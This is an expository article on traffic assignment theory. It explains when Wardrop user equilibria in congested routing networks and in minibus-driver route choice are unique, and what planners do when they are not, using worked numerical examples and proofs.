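# Non-unique user equilibria in congested routing and the rules for choosing among them

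## The routing game and its equilibrium

A routing game models travellers who each choose a route through a network, where the cost of each route depends on how many others choose it. Transport planners use these models to forecast how traffic will spread over a proposed road, or over existing roads after a new toll. The usual forecast is a user equilibrium, or Wardrop equilibrium, in which no traveller can lower their own cost by switching routes. Many networks have more than one such equilibrium. When two routes are equally good, travellers have no reason to prefer either, and quite different traffic patterns can satisfy the definition. A planner who needs a single forecast must then add a rule for choosing among them, and that rule can change which toll or fare looks best.

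In game theory, a game is a situation in which each person's result depends on what everyone chooses. Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *Transportation Network Analysis*, introduce the idea with Alice and Bob, who have just broken up and each want to go out in a town with two bars without meeting the other. If Alice goes to one bar and Bob to the other, neither gains by switching, so the outcome is an equilibrium. The reverse arrangement is also an equilibrium, and the game gives no basis for predicting which of the two will occur.

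Traffic is a game with many players, and one more car on a motorway adds almost nothing to anyone's travel time. Modellers therefore treat drivers as a continuous mass and allow fractional flows, such as 12.5 vehicles. A game of this kind is called nonatomic. The assumption makes large problems solvable and introduces little error on roads that carry hundreds or thousands of vehicles an hour. It also simplifies the driver's decision, because a driver thinking of switching routes can take the present travel times as fixed.

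### Links, routes and costs

A network consists of road segments, called links, joined at junctions. A route is a chain of links from a start to an end. A start and an end together form an origin-destination pair, and the number of people travelling from one to the other is the pair's demand, dₖ for pair k. In the basic model, demand is fixed and travellers choose only their routes.

The route flow hᵣ is the number of drivers on route r. The link flow xₐ is the number of drivers on link a, which is the sum of hᵣ over all routes that use the link. Each link has a cost tₐ(xₐ) that depends on its flow, and the cost of a route, cᵣ, is the sum of the costs of its links. A common formula for tₐ, named after the US Bureau of Public Roads, is the empty-road time multiplied by 1 + 0.15 (xₐ/uₐ)⁴, where uₐ is the link's capacity. Under this formula, driving the link takes 15% longer at capacity than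 on an empty road, and 3.4 times as long at twice capacity, which represents a long queue.

The cost of a route can include money as well as time. In *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling*, the UK Department for Transport tells modellers to divide running costs and road charges by the traveller's value of time and add the results to journey time. A £2 toll is then equivalent to ten extra minutes for someone who values an hour at £12 and five for someone who values it at £24, which is one reason planners sort travellers into classes.

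### Wardrop's condition

In 1952 Wardrop, in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, asked how to estimate where traffic would go after a road improvement. The usual method was to assume speeds and assign every vehicle to the quickest route. Wardrop objected that speeds depend on flow, so moving the traffic changes the speeds that justified the move. He proposed instead that "the journey times on all the routes actually used are equal", and shorter than the time a single vehicle would take on any unused route. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) traces the idea to two earlier writers, Kohl and Knight, though it became known by Wardrop's name.

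As an inequality the condition reads as follows. For any two routes r and s that serve the same origin-destination pair,

if hᵣ > 0, then cᵣ(h) ≤ cₛ(h),

where h is the full list of route flows. In words, if anyone uses a route, no other route open to them is cheaper. Two used routes must therefore cost the same, since each has to be no dearer than the other.

For example, suppose ten units of drivers (a unit might be a hundred cars) travel from one town to another by two routes. Route A costs 10 + x when x units use it, and route B costs 14 + x. If both routes carry traffic at equilibrium, their costs must be equal, so 10 + x_A = 14 + x_B. The flows must also add up to ten, so seven units take A, three take B, and both routes cost 17. No driver can then lower their cost by switching. Any other split gives some drivers a reason to switch. With five units on each route, A costs 15 and B costs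 19, so drivers move from B to A until the costs are equal.

The guess can be wrong. If B's fixed part is 22 instead of 14, the same two equations put eleven units on A and minus one on B. A flow can't be negative, so the method drops route B, and all ten units take A at a cost of 20 while B stays empty at a cost of 22. Boyles and colleagues teach this guess-and-check method and apply it to a more realistic pair of roads, using the Bureau of Public Roads formula for travel times. In their example, 7,000 vehicles an hour choose between a 20-minute road of capacity 4,400 and a 10-minute road of capacity 2,200. At equilibrium, 3,376 take the first road and 3,624 take the second, and both roads take 21.0 minutes.

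Suppose B's fixed part is exactly 20 and all ten units take A. The cost on A is then 20, and a driver alone on B would also face a cost of 20. Wardrop's wording requires the unused route to be strictly worse, which rules this allocation out. Every other allocation fails as well, so on a literal reading the game has no equilibrium. The inequality above admits this allocation because it allows an unused route to tie with a used one. Later statements are consistent with the inequality: the British guidance allows unused routes to have "equal or greater cost", and Milchtaich (2005), in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, interprets Wardrop the same way.

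The condition makes the fairly strong assumption that all drivers want the lowest-cost route and know the cost of every route. Boyles and colleagues defend this assumption for commuters, who make the same trip daily and learn the roads, but concede that it would describe tourists in a national park poorly. The model also assumes that conditions are steady over some period, typically an hour, so it does not track how queues build up and clear.

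An equilibrium also need not be efficient. Wardrop's paper gives a second criterion, which minimizes average journey time. In the ten-unit example, this puts six units on A and four on B, at costs of 16 and 18. The total cost is then 168, compared with 170 at equilibrium. Without intervention, this split would not last, because drivers on B could lower their cost by switching to A. A toll on A equivalent to two units of cost would make the six-four split an equilibrium, since both routes would then cost a driver 18.

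### Drivers who earn money

Some drivers are at work, and they look for the route that pays best. Jalota and Tsao (2026), in *Informal and Privatized Transit*, study minibus drivers who choose which of a fixed set of routes to serve during the rush hour. Extra minibuses do not slow the road in their basic model. The drivers compete for passengers. If xᵢ drivers work route i and carry Λᵢ(xᵢ) riders between them, at a profit of pᵢ per rider, they share the takings equally and each earns

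πᵢ(xᵢ) = pᵢ Λᵢ(xᵢ) / xᵢ.

This is the payoff per driver. The equilibrium condition is Wardrop's with the inequality reversed: if xᵢ > 0, then πᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ πⱼ(xⱼ) for every route j. All used routes therefore give the same payoff, and no unused route gives a higher one. For a route with no drivers, Jalota and Tsao use the limit of the payoff as the number of drivers approaches zero.

Suppose two routes already have enough minibuses to carry everyone who wants to ride, so another driver brings in no new passengers. One route earns 60 in total and the other 40. Ten units of drivers settle at six on the first route and four on the second, and each unit earns 10. The commuter's version is a special case in which the payoff is the negative of the travel cost. The costs 10 + x and 14 + x rise with every extra driver, but Jalota and Tsao prove only that the per-driver payoff never rises as drivers join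 a route, and it can stay level for a while.

### What can differ between equilibria

When two routes give a driver the same cost or payoff, Wardrop's condition does not determine which one the driver takes. In the first example, it fixes the split at seven and three but not which units make up the seven. If the units were ten named people, there would be 120 ways to choose the seven. Milchtaich makes the general point that when all users are alike, any two groups of equal size on different routes can swap places without disturbing the equilibrium.

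If two identical commuters swap routes, nothing that a planner could measure changes. Other differences between equilibria do matter, and a claim that "the equilibrium is unique" can be about any of four quantities.

Of these, each traveller's cost varies least between equilibria. When users are alike, or their costs differ only by a fixed amount on each link, each traveller has the same cost in every equilibrium. Milchtaich also built networks where a traveller's cost can differ between equilibria, because congestion affects some groups of users more than others.

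Link flow is the amount of traffic on a road, as a roadside counter would record it. Correa and Stier-Moses state the standard result that link flows are unique if the travel time on every link strictly rises with traffic. This follows because the equilibrium minimises a single function of the flows, Beckmann's potential. If travel times do not strictly rise, the link flows may not be unique. For example, if two parallel roads each take twenty minutes however many cars use them, every split of the traffic between them is an equilibrium. Everybody spends twenty minutes in all of these equilibria, so the travel time is unique but the link flows are not.

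Route flow is harder to determine. Boyles and colleagues give an example with 60 travellers who go from A to B and then on to C, with an upper and a lower link on each leg. At equilibrium the links of the first leg carry 30 each, and those of the second carry 40 and 20. The flows could be 20 on upper-upper, 10 on upper-lower, 20 on lower-upper and 10 on lower-lower, or they could be 30, 0, 10 and 20 in the same order. Both sets of flows produce the same traffic on every link, and hence the same travel times, as does any weighted average of the two, so there are infinitely many equilibrium route flows. City networks are prone to the same problem because they have far more routes than links. *Network Models of Route Choice*, from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, cites practical networks with more than ten thousand links and a billion used routes.

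Class flow is the number of travellers of each kind, such as cars and lorries, on each link. Florian and Morosan (2014), in *On Uniqueness and Proportionality in Multi-Class Equilibrium Assignment*, treat the uniqueness of class flows separately from the uniqueness of total flows. The ten-unit example shows why. Suppose that four of the ten units are lorries, that a unit of lorries slows the road as much as a unit of cars, and that both kinds of driver face the same costs. Route A could carry all four lorry units and three units of cars, with the other three units of cars on B. Alternatively, B could carry three lorry units, with the fourth on A alongside all six units of cars. Both allocations put seven units on A and three on B, and every driver faces a cost of 17, so the class flows can differ even when the total flows and costs are the same.

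### Why analysts want a single answer

People who live along route B would like to know which it will be. Road engineers would too, since by a common rule of thumb, pavement damage is proportional to the fourth power of a vehicle's weight. Boyles and colleagues list other forecasts that need more than link totals. Planners ask which neighbourhoods a road serves to see who gains and who loses from widening it. Estimates of exhaust fumes depend on how far each car has already driven, because cold engines pollute more. Software vendors advertise that their products can make these forecasts, but the forecasts depend on route flows, which the equilibrium condition does not uniquely determine. Boyles and colleagues think it inappropriate for serious planning to use whichever solution turns up and hope it is right.

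Comparing policies raises the same difficulty. Suppose a planner models route B before and after a change that affects nobody's travel cost, such as repainting the signs. If the computer returns the lorry-free equilibrium for the first run and the all-lorry equilibrium for the second, the lorries will appear to result from the repainting. The error would be much harder to spot with a scheme that does change travel costs, such as a bypass, because the scheme would cause some of the difference between the two runs.

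Prices alone can also create ties. Let route A take 15 minutes and route B 20, whatever the traffic, and let a planner put a toll on A that is worth exactly five minutes to every driver. Each driver is now indifferent between the routes, so every split is an equilibrium, and anywhere from none to all ten units of traffic might pay the toll. If the toll were a penny lower, everyone would take A and pay it. Finding the best price, given how drivers will respond, is a bilevel problem, and at a tie like this one it has no definite answer without a selection rule that picks one equilibrium.

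## What the proofs show to be unique

A tie leaves only some quantities undetermined, and for a large class of networks, proofs show which quantities are the same in every equilibrium. In this class, all travellers face the same costs, and the cost of each link depends only on the traffic on that link. The cost must be a continuous function of traffic, with no jumps, and must not fall as traffic grows. The Bureau of Public Roads formula meets these conditions, and so does a road that takes twenty minutes regardless of traffic.

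### Beckmann's potential

Wardrop's condition is a long list of inequalities, one for each pair of routes. In 1956 Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten found a single function of the link flows that does the work of the whole list:

B(x) = Σₐ ∫ tₐ(z) dz, with each integral running from 0 to xₐ.

For each link, the integral is the area under the cost curve from zero flow to the current flow. If drivers joined the link one at a time and each incurred only the cost at the moment of joining, the area would be their combined cost. It leaves out the delay that later arrivals impose on earlier ones, so B is not the total travel cost. In the ten-unit example, with costs 10 + x and 14 + x, putting x units on route A gives B = x² − 14x + 190. B is lowest at the equilibrium, x = 7, where it equals 141. At x = 6, where the total travel cost is lowest, B is 142.

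Boyles and colleagues explain the odd formula by working backwards. At the minimum of a function of the route flows, the function has the same slope with respect to the flow on every route in use, and no unused route has a lower slope. If each route's slope equaled its cost, this would be Wardrop's condition, so the task is to find a function with those slopes. Adding up integrals of the link costs gives such a function. Adding up integrals of the route costs doesn't, because routes overlap and the cost of one depends on the traffic on others.

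Adding a small amount of traffic, ε, to route r raises the flow on each of its links by ε, so B rises by about ε times the sum of those links' costs, which is ε cᵣ. Moving ε from route r to route s therefore changes B by about ε(cₛ − cᵣ). If a route flow h minimises B and route r carries some traffic, moving some of that traffic to any other route s that serves the same travellers can't lower B, so cᵣ ≤ cₛ. This is the equilibrium inequality, so every minimiser of B is an equilibrium.

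The converse uses the assumption that costs never fall. The area under a curve that never falls is a convex function of the flow, meaning that its graph never bends downwards and lies on or above each of its tangents. Let h be an equilibrium and let g be any other route flow that meets the same demand. The tangent at h gives

B(g) ≥ B(h) + Σᵣ cᵣ(h)(gᵣ − hᵣ).

The sum on the right is the total travel cost of g minus that of h, both calculated at the costs that prevail in h. Everyone in h travels at the lowest of those costs, so the total for g can't be smaller. Hence B(g) ≥ B(h), and every equilibrium minimises B. Since B is continuous and the flows that meet the demand form a closed and bounded set, B has a minimum, so at least one equilibrium exists.

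Correa and Stier-Moses note that if travel time on some link falls as traffic grows, the minimisers of B are still equilibria, but B may have several local minima.

### Link flows when costs strictly rise

If every link's cost strictly rises with its traffic, the area under each link's cost curve is a strictly convex function of its flow. Its value halfway between two different flows is smaller than the average of its values at those flows.

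Take two equilibria whose link flows, x and y, differ on at least one link. Half of one route flow plus half of the other still meets every demand, so the midpoint of x and y is a possible traffic pattern. On each link where x and y differ, the area at the midpoint is below the average of the two areas, and on every other link it is the same. Adding up the links gives

B(midpoint) < ½B(x) + ½B(y).

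But x and y both minimise B, so the right-hand side is the minimum of B, and no feasible flow can give a smaller value. The two equilibria must therefore have the same link flows.

Boyles and colleagues prove this by calculus, assuming that every cost curve has a positive slope everywhere. Taken literally, this assumption excludes their own standard formula, the Bureau of Public Roads curve, which has zero slope on an empty road. They leave the proof for strictly rising costs as an exercise, and the midpoint argument proves that case.

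If link flows are the same in every equilibrium, so are link costs, route costs and the total time travellers spend on the network. The revenue from a fixed toll on a link is also the same, because the toll only adds a constant to the link's cost, which still rises strictly with flow. In the earlier example, the share of traffic paying the toll could be anywhere from none to all only because neither road slowed down with use.

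### Link costs when some are flat

When the cost curves have flat stretches, B is still convex but not strictly convex, so the midpoint argument fails. *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Wang, Shao and Wu, 2026) proves a weaker result in a few lines and credits it to earlier work.

Let x and y be the link flows of two equilibria. Both minimize B, and B is convex, so B is constant along the straight line from x to y. B is a sum of convex terms, one per link. If any term curved upwards somewhere along the line, B would too, because no other term can curve downwards to offset it. Each term is therefore a straight line between xₐ and yₐ, with a constant slope. That slope is the link's cost, so the cost is the same at every flow between xₐ and yₐ, and tₐ(xₐ) = tₐ(yₐ).

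Each link thus has the same cost in all equilibria, although its traffic may differ, and so do each trip and all travellers together. The proof also shows that flow can vary only on links whose cost is constant over the range in question. For example, suppose a road that takes 10 + x minutes is added to the earlier pair that always take twenty, and thirty units of traffic choose among the three. The new road carries ten units in every equilibrium, because its cost strictly rises with traffic. The other twenty units can divide between the original roads in any way. The number of drivers who work for earnings can likewise vary on routes where the payoff per driver is constant.

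Wang and colleagues also show that the minimum value of B is a smooth function of demand, and that its slope with respect to each origin-destination pair's demand is the cost that the pair's travellers face. A smooth function has only one slope at each point, so this is a second way to see that the cost is unique. In the ten-unit example, an eleventh unit raises the minimum from 141 to 158.25. The increase of 17.25 is the average of the cost before, 17, and the cost after, 17.5. Wang and colleagues treat costs as a function of demand, but not equilibrium route flows, since one demand may have many such flows.

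### Route flows when link flows are fixed

If travellers switch routes but every link carries the same traffic as before, no cost changes and the equilibrium inequality still holds. B is strictly convex in link flows, but it stays constant under any change in route flows that leaves link flows unchanged.

The earlier example of 60 travellers going from A to B to C shows such a direction. Adding one traveller each to the upper-upper and lower-lower routes, and taking one each from upper-lower and lower-upper, leaves every link's flow unchanged, because each link gains one traveller and loses one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Day-to-Day Dynamical Approach to the Most Likely User Equilibrium Problem*, point out that in a network of this shape every rearrangement that keeps the link flows the same is a multiple of this one. The first set of flows given earlier has 20 travellers on upper-upper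 and 10 each on upper-lower and lower-lower. From there, making the change ten times empties upper-lower, and reversing it ten times empties lower-lower, so the upper-upper route may carry anything from 10 to 30 of the 60 travellers.

*Balancing Traffic in Networks* (Mertikopoulos and Moustakas, 2009), a study of how users learn routes, lists two earlier papers that mistakenly assume strictly rising costs make the whole equilibrium unique.

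With several origins, equilibrium may not determine which trips use which road, even on a very small network. Suppose 500 trips go from P to Q and 500 from R to S, and both groups must cross a river by one of two identical bridges, north and south. Each bridge takes 10 + x/100 minutes when x trips use it. The access roads on either side take a fixed time, the same for both bridges. Crossing times strictly increase with flow, so the bridge flows are unique, and by symmetry each bridge carries 500 trips and takes 15 minutes.

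Let t be the number of trips from P to Q that use the north bridge. The other 500 − t use the south bridge. For the north bridge to carry 500 trips, 500 − t of the trips from R to S must use it, which leaves t of them on the south bridge. Every value of t from 0 to 500 gives an equilibrium. At t = 0, all the P–Q trips use the south bridge and all the R–S trips use the north. At t = 500 the reverse is true, and at t = 250 both groups split evenly. In every case, each bridge carries 500 trips and every traveller takes 15 minutes to cross.

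A planner who asks what share of the north bridge's traffic comes from P could therefore get any answer from 0 to 100%. If the city closed the north bridge for a night, the model would forecast the same delays for every value of t, but t determines which drivers would lose their usual route. Borchers, Breeuwsma and colleagues (2015), in *Traffic user equilibrium and proportionality*, give proportionality conditions that leave a single route flow, here t = 250. These conditions don't follow from Wardrop's condition and have to be added to it.

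### The shape and size of the equilibrium set

In the bridge example, the equilibria form a line segment with t = 0 at one end and t = 500 at the other. In general they form a polytope, which is a bounded region cut out by linear constraints, like a polygon or a cube but possibly in many more dimensions. When link costs strictly rise, let x* be the unique link flow. A route flow h is an equilibrium exactly when

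- hᵣ ≥ 0 for every route r;
- the flows on the routes of each origin-destination pair k add up to dₖ;
- the flows on the routes through each link a add up to x*ₐ.

When some link costs are constant over a range of flows, each link's flow must lie in the interval where its cost equals its equilibrium value, and only least-cost routes may carry traffic. These constraints are linear, so the set of equilibria is still a polytope, and any weighted average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium.

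Mertikopoulos and Moustakas measure the size of the equilibrium set with a number they call the network's redundancy. Some shifts of traffic between routes keep each pair's demand constant and leave the traffic on every link unchanged. The redundancy is the dimension of the set of these shifts, which is the kernel of the linear map from demand-preserving shifts to changes in link flows. For strictly rising costs, they show that the dimension of the equilibrium set is at most the redundancy, and equal to it if some equilibrium uses every route.

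In the simple case of the two bridges, there are four routes, two for each pair. With both demands fixed, *a* trips from P to Q and *b* trips from R to S can move independently from the south bridge to the north bridge. The north bridge then gains *a* + *b* trips and the south bridge loses the same number. The bridge flows don't change if *b* = −*a*, so the redundancy is one. Some equilibria use all four routes, so the equilibrium set also has dimension one.

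For strictly rising costs, the exact count needs only the routes that carry traffic in at least one equilibrium:

dimension = routes − pairs − independent changes in link flow.

The last term is the number of independent ways in which shifts among those routes can change link flows. The count is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 for the bridges and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, a single point, for the ten-unit example. With a third origin-destination pair using the same bridges, it is 6 − 3 − 1 = 2. The count grows much faster when travellers make several choices in a row. Suppose one group passes ten places in a row where the road divides into two parallel links, and uses all twenty links. There are then 1,024 routes but only ten independent changes in link flow, so the set of equilibria has 1,024 − 1 − 10 = 1,013 dimensions.

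City networks have so many origin-destination pairs that the redundancy can hardly be zero. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas prove that if each pair has at least two routes, the redundancy is at least the number of pairs minus the number of links. By Boyles and colleagues' rule of thumb, a network with 1,000 junctions has three or four thousand links and could have roughly a million pairs, so the redundancy would be at least 996,000. The dimension of the equilibrium set would be lower, because many of the available routes would be too slow for anyone to use, and a pair that uses only one route in every equilibrium adds nothing to the dimension. Even so, the large redundancy suggests that the link flows constrain the route flows only weakly.

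The equilibrium route flow is unique when every shift of traffic among the routes that equilibrium traffic can use changes the flow on at least one link. This is guaranteed if each route has a link that no other route uses. *An Exact Counterexample to Affine-Like Price-of-Anarchy Shape in Quartic BPR Routing* (2026), a paper on how the inefficiency of equilibrium varies with demand, contains a three-route network of this kind. The flow on each route equals the flow on its own link, so the equilibrium is unique even though all three routes are in use. Li and colleagues give the general algebraic condition, which is that the table recording which links belong to which routes has linearly independent columns. They add that practical networks rarely satisfy it.

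A network that fails the condition can still have a single equilibrium if some roads are empty. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas prove that an equilibrium is the only one if each pair has one route that is strictly faster than all its alternatives. They also claim that, on a network with positive redundancy, the equilibrium is unique only at a corner of the set of possible flows, with each pair on a single route, but this is too narrow. Suppose that in the A–B–C network the upper link of the first leg is so slow that all 60 travellers take the lower one, while on the second leg 40 still take the upper link and 20 the lower. The route flows can only be 40 on lower-upper and 20 on lower-lower, so the equilibrium is unique, although the network has a redundancy of one and two routes are in use.

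### Costs that depend on several flows

All of this assumes that a link's cost depends only on its own traffic. In a town it usually depends on the crossing traffic too, and *The existence, uniqueness and stability of traffic equilibria* (Smith, 1979) sets out conditions designed for junctions where this happens. Boyles and colleagues mention other examples, such as slip roads, where drivers wait for gaps in the main flow, and country roads, where oncoming traffic makes it harder to overtake.

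Beckmann's potential carries over only if the interactions are symmetric, meaning that an extra car on link a adds as much to the cost of link b as an extra car on b adds to the cost of a. Slip roads violate this condition because the main flow delays the joining traffic far more than the joining traffic delays the main flow. For example, if a side road costs 2s + m and a main road costs 2m, where s and m are the flows on the side and main roads, the value of B at s = 2 and m = 4 depends on the order in which the traffic is added. Filling the side road first gives areas of 4 and 16, a total of 20, while filling the main road first gives 16 and 12, a total of 28. There is therefore no single function to minimise.

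Smith, and Dafermos in *Traffic Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities* (1980), used a different description that needs no potential. A link flow x̂ is an equilibrium if and only if

Σₐ tₐ(x̂)(x̂ₐ − xₐ) ≤ 0 for every feasible link flow x.

This is a variational inequality, a condition that one point must satisfy against all other points in a set. It means that if costs stayed fixed at their present values, no reassignment of the travellers would lower the total cost. As in the proof about B, if everyone is on a least-cost route, no reassignment at fixed costs can lower the total, and if someone isn't, moving that person to one lowers it. In the ten-unit example, both routes cost 17 at equilibrium, so any split of the ten units at those costs totals 170. At the five-five split, the costs are 15 and 19 and the total is also 170, but sending everyone by route A at those fixed costs would total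 only 150, so the split does not satisfy the condition.

Continuous costs are enough for an equilibrium to exist. Uniqueness needs strict monotonicity, which means that for any two different link flows x and y,

Σₐ (tₐ(x) − tₐ(y))(xₐ − yₐ) > 0.

To prove this, suppose x and y are both equilibria. Then Σₐ tₐ(x)(xₐ − yₐ) ≤ 0 and Σₐ tₐ(y)(yₐ − xₐ) ≤ 0. Adding these gives Σₐ (tₐ(x) − tₐ(y))(xₐ − yₐ) ≤ 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity unless x = y. When each cost depends only on its own link, strictly rising costs are strictly monotone, so the earlier theorem on link flows is a special case. The costs of the side road and main road are also strictly monotone, although they have no potential. If six units of traffic choose between the two roads, the only equilibrium puts two units on the side road and four on the main road, at a cost of 8 on each.

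Roughly, a link's own traffic has to affect its cost more than traffic elsewhere does. Boyles and colleagues warn students not to confuse this condition with costs that rise with every flow. In their example, two links cost x₁ + 2x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂, so both costs rise with both flows. But between the flows (6, 0) and (0, 6), multiplying each link's change in cost by its change in flow and adding the results gives −72, while the condition requires a positive sum. The network has several equilibria. Its interactions are symmetric, so a potential exists, but the potential isn't convex and doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium.

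When the monotonicity sum is never negative but can be zero, equilibrium costs need not be unique, although they were with flat links. Suppose two parallel links cost 6 + 2x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ + 2x₂ and carry six units of traffic between them. For any two flows, the monotonicity sum equals twice the square of the difference in total traffic, so it is never negative. With the total held at six, both links cost 12 + x₁ however the traffic is split. Every split is therefore an equilibrium, and the cost to each traveller ranges from 12 to 18. The uniqueness proof for flat links relied on a potential, and these link costs have none.

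Li and colleagues restate Dafermos's results for link flows and route flows. If link costs are strictly monotone, the equilibrium link flow is unique and a polytope of route flows produces it, as in the case without interactions. The route flow is also unique if route costs are strictly monotone as functions of the route flows. The two-bridge example shows how easily this second condition fails, because changing t alters the route flows but no cost, so the sum that strict monotonicity requires to be positive is zero.

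The same test explains why class flows can differ. To model cars and lorries, planners give each class its own copy of the network and let traffic on one copy slow traffic on the other. In the earlier lorry example, swapping three units of lorries for three units of cars changes the flows on all the copies but no cost. The sum is again zero, so strict monotonicity fails however steeply costs rise with total traffic.

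## Routes that pay every driver the same

Travel costs are rarely constant on a busy road because each extra car slows the others. But a minibus driver who joins a route where passengers are still waiting doesn't reduce the other drivers' earnings, so up to a point, the route pays every driver the same amount however many work it. Drivers who work for money can therefore face ties between routes that commuters on congested roads seldom do. Jalota and Tsao's minibus model shows where these ties come from.

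### What a driver earns in a rush hour

Each vehicle in the model has F seats, and the rush hour lasts H minutes. A driver repeatedly fills the seats at the start of the route, drives to the far end and returns empty, because nearly everyone travels in the same direction during rush hour. If the round trip takes L minutes, a driver makes H/L trips and carries FH/L riders.

Each rider pays a fare q. A trip costs the driver c in fuel and wear, or c/F per rider, so the margin on each rider is p = q − c/F. While there are enough riders to fill every vehicle, each driver earns

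π = p × F × H / L.

The number of drivers doesn't appear in this formula, so the payoff is flat. It stays flat until the route runs out of riders. If N people want to travel, x drivers can carry them all once x reaches

k = N × L / (F × H).

Beyond k, extra drivers bring in no extra fares, so each earns pN/x, which falls with every arrival.

The flat stretch exists only if riders refuse to queue. Let S be the longest wait, in minutes, that a rider would accept before choosing an alternative such as walking. If S is zero, riders take the alternative whenever there is a queue, and full vehicles run only during the peak. If S is positive, a shortage of drivers produces a queue. To avoid the longest waits, some riders then travel earlier or later than they would like, so full vehicles run for longer than H minutes.

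Jalota and Tsao calculate how much longer by adapting a standard model of rush-hour queues by the economist William Vickrey. Suppose riders mind a minute of arriving early E times as much as a minute of waiting, and a minute of arriving late G times as much. With x drivers on the route, each driver's payoff is then

π(x) = p (F/L) [H + S (1/E + 1/G)(1 − x/k)].

The second term in the square brackets is the overtime, the number of minutes for which full vehicles run beyond the peak. It is longest when the route has hardly any drivers. Each new driver shortens the queue, fewer riders shift their journeys, and every driver loses some overtime, until none is left at k drivers. The payoff therefore falls from the very first driver. (If S is so large that the overtime could exceed H, the route serves all its riders before k drivers arrive, and the payoff follows pN/x from that point.)

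When S is zero, riders are indifferent between walking and taking a minibus with no queue, so any number of them up to the vehicles' capacity might ride. Jalota and Tsao assume that as many ride as there is room for. The drivers' flat payoff therefore depends on this tie-breaking rule for riders. If half of the indifferent riders walked, the route would run out of passengers with half as many drivers.

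### Eighty drivers on two routes

Suppose drivers run rickshaws with two passenger seats during a 120-minute peak. A round trip on route A takes 60 minutes, so a driver makes two trips and carries 4 riders. Each rider pays 30 and each trip costs the driver 10, so the driver earns 25 per rider after costs, or 100 in total. A round trip on route B takes 24 minutes, so a driver makes five trips and carries 10 riders. Each rider pays 12 and each trip costs the driver 4, so the driver earns 10 per rider after costs, which is also 100 in total.

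Route A has 240 people who want to travel and route B has 600, and none of them will queue. Drivers on each route therefore earn 100 each if there are 60 or fewer of them on that route. If there are more than 60, they share 6,000.

Suppose 80 drivers choose between the routes. If 20 to 60 of them take A, then 20 to 60 take B, every driver earns 100, and nobody can earn more by switching. If more than 60 take A, each of them earns less than 100 while B still pays 100, so some switch to B. Likewise, if more than 60 take B, some switch to A. The equilibria are therefore all the allocations with 20 to 60 drivers on A.

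| Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Riders on A | Riders on B | All riders served | Drivers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 80 | 600 | 680 | 8,000 |
| 40 | 40 | 160 | 400 | 560 | 8,000 |
| 60 | 20 | 240 | 200 | 440 | 8,000 |

Drivers earn 8,000 in total in every equilibrium. Jalota and Tsao note that, in their model, total profit is the same in every equilibrium for any fixed fares. This parallels the earlier result that each traveller's cost is unique even when links are flat.

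Total ridership, unlike driver earnings, can differ between equilibria. A driver who earns π on a route with margin p carries π/p riders, which is 4 on A and 10 on B. Each time a driver moves from B to A, driver earnings stay the same but total ridership falls by six. If the two margins were equal, total ridership would also be the same in every equilibrium, although some neighbourhoods would still gain service at the expense of others.

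Whether those 240 riders matter depends on why the payoff is flat. In this model it is flat because riders are exactly as well off walking, so nobody who misses a rickshaw loses anything. Jalota and Tsao also define total welfare as riders' gains over their alternative plus drivers' profit, and in the example it equals 8,000 in every equilibrium. A city might still prefer 680 riders to 440, for instance because the other 240 would otherwise drive. Riders would also lose out if they valued the ride highly but had no way to wait for it. Ride-hailing models often leave out queues and assume that a vehicle shortage turns riders away.

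The example has multiple equilibria only when there are too few drivers to fill both routes. With 60 drivers or fewer, any split is an equilibrium, and 60 drivers could serve anywhere from 240 to 600 riders. With 120 drivers, both routes are exactly full and the only equilibrium is 60 on each. With 150, the only equilibrium is 75 on each. The drivers on each route split its 6,000, for a payoff of 80 each, and all 840 riders travel.

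### When the equilibria form a continuum

Jalota and Tsao prove that the equilibrium is unique if S and the margin p are both positive on every route. Every payoff then strictly falls as drivers join, and the monotonicity argument that gives unique link flows applies with its signs reversed. The condition is not necessary, as the case of 150 drivers shows. The equilibrium is also unique if just one route has a flat payoff, because the numbers of drivers on all the other routes are fixed and the flat route must take the remaining drivers.

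A continuum of equilibria requires at least two routes that are flat at the equilibrium payoff. At least one of them must have drivers who could leave, and a different one must be able to take them without its payoff falling. With m routes flat at that payoff, the equilibrium set has m − 1 dimensions, provided these routes carry some drivers but are not all full.

Adding a third route to the example shows how flat and falling routes combine. Route C takes 24 minutes like B, but its margin is 15, so a driver with a full vehicle earns 150. Only 200 people want to travel on it, enough to fill 20 vehicles. If more than 20 drivers take C, they share 3,000. With 80 drivers, 30 take C in every equilibrium, because its payoff then falls to 100, the same as on A and B. The other 50 can split between A and B in any way.

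The option not to drive also acts as a flat route. Jalota and Tsao represent the wage a driver could earn elsewhere as an extra route that pays this wage to any number of drivers and carries no riders. If the outside wage is exactly 100, a single flat minibus route at 100 is enough to create a continuum of equilibria. In the two-route example, the number of drivers working the minibus routes could then be anything from 0 to 80, and the number of riders anything from 0 to 680.

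Taxi drivers can face the same kind of payoff, as in the model of a city's cab market in Lagos (1996), *An Alternative Approach to Market Frictions*. A cab is sure of a fare as long as cabs at its location do not outnumber the people who want a ride there. Once they do, each additional cab lowers the chance of a fare. If all locations offer the same expected profit per ride and the city has fewer cabs than would-be passengers, there is a continuum of equilibria. If it has more cabs than passengers, the equilibrium is unique. Each cab takes one passenger at a time, so every equilibrium in the continuum produces the same number of rides, but the locations where passengers are left without a cab differ.

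### How exceptional an exact tie is

Two flat routes pay the same only if p/L is the same on both, because the number of seats and the length of the peak cancel out. In the example, 25/60 equals 10/24. If margins and travel times were arbitrary numbers, the two ratios would almost never be equal. In this model, S must also be exactly zero on each flat route, which is a further coincidence.

*Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* (Milchtaich, 2000) makes the idea of a rare coincidence precise for a related class of games, in which each player picks one action and its payoff strictly falls as more players pick it. Players may differ in how much they like each action and in how much they mind crowding. The number of players on each action and each player's payoff are the same in every equilibrium. Who takes which action can vary only in exceptional games, since arbitrarily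 close to any such game there is another with a single equilibrium. The theorem does not cover payoffs that stay constant as more players pick an action, though a small change to those payoffs usually removes the ties as well.

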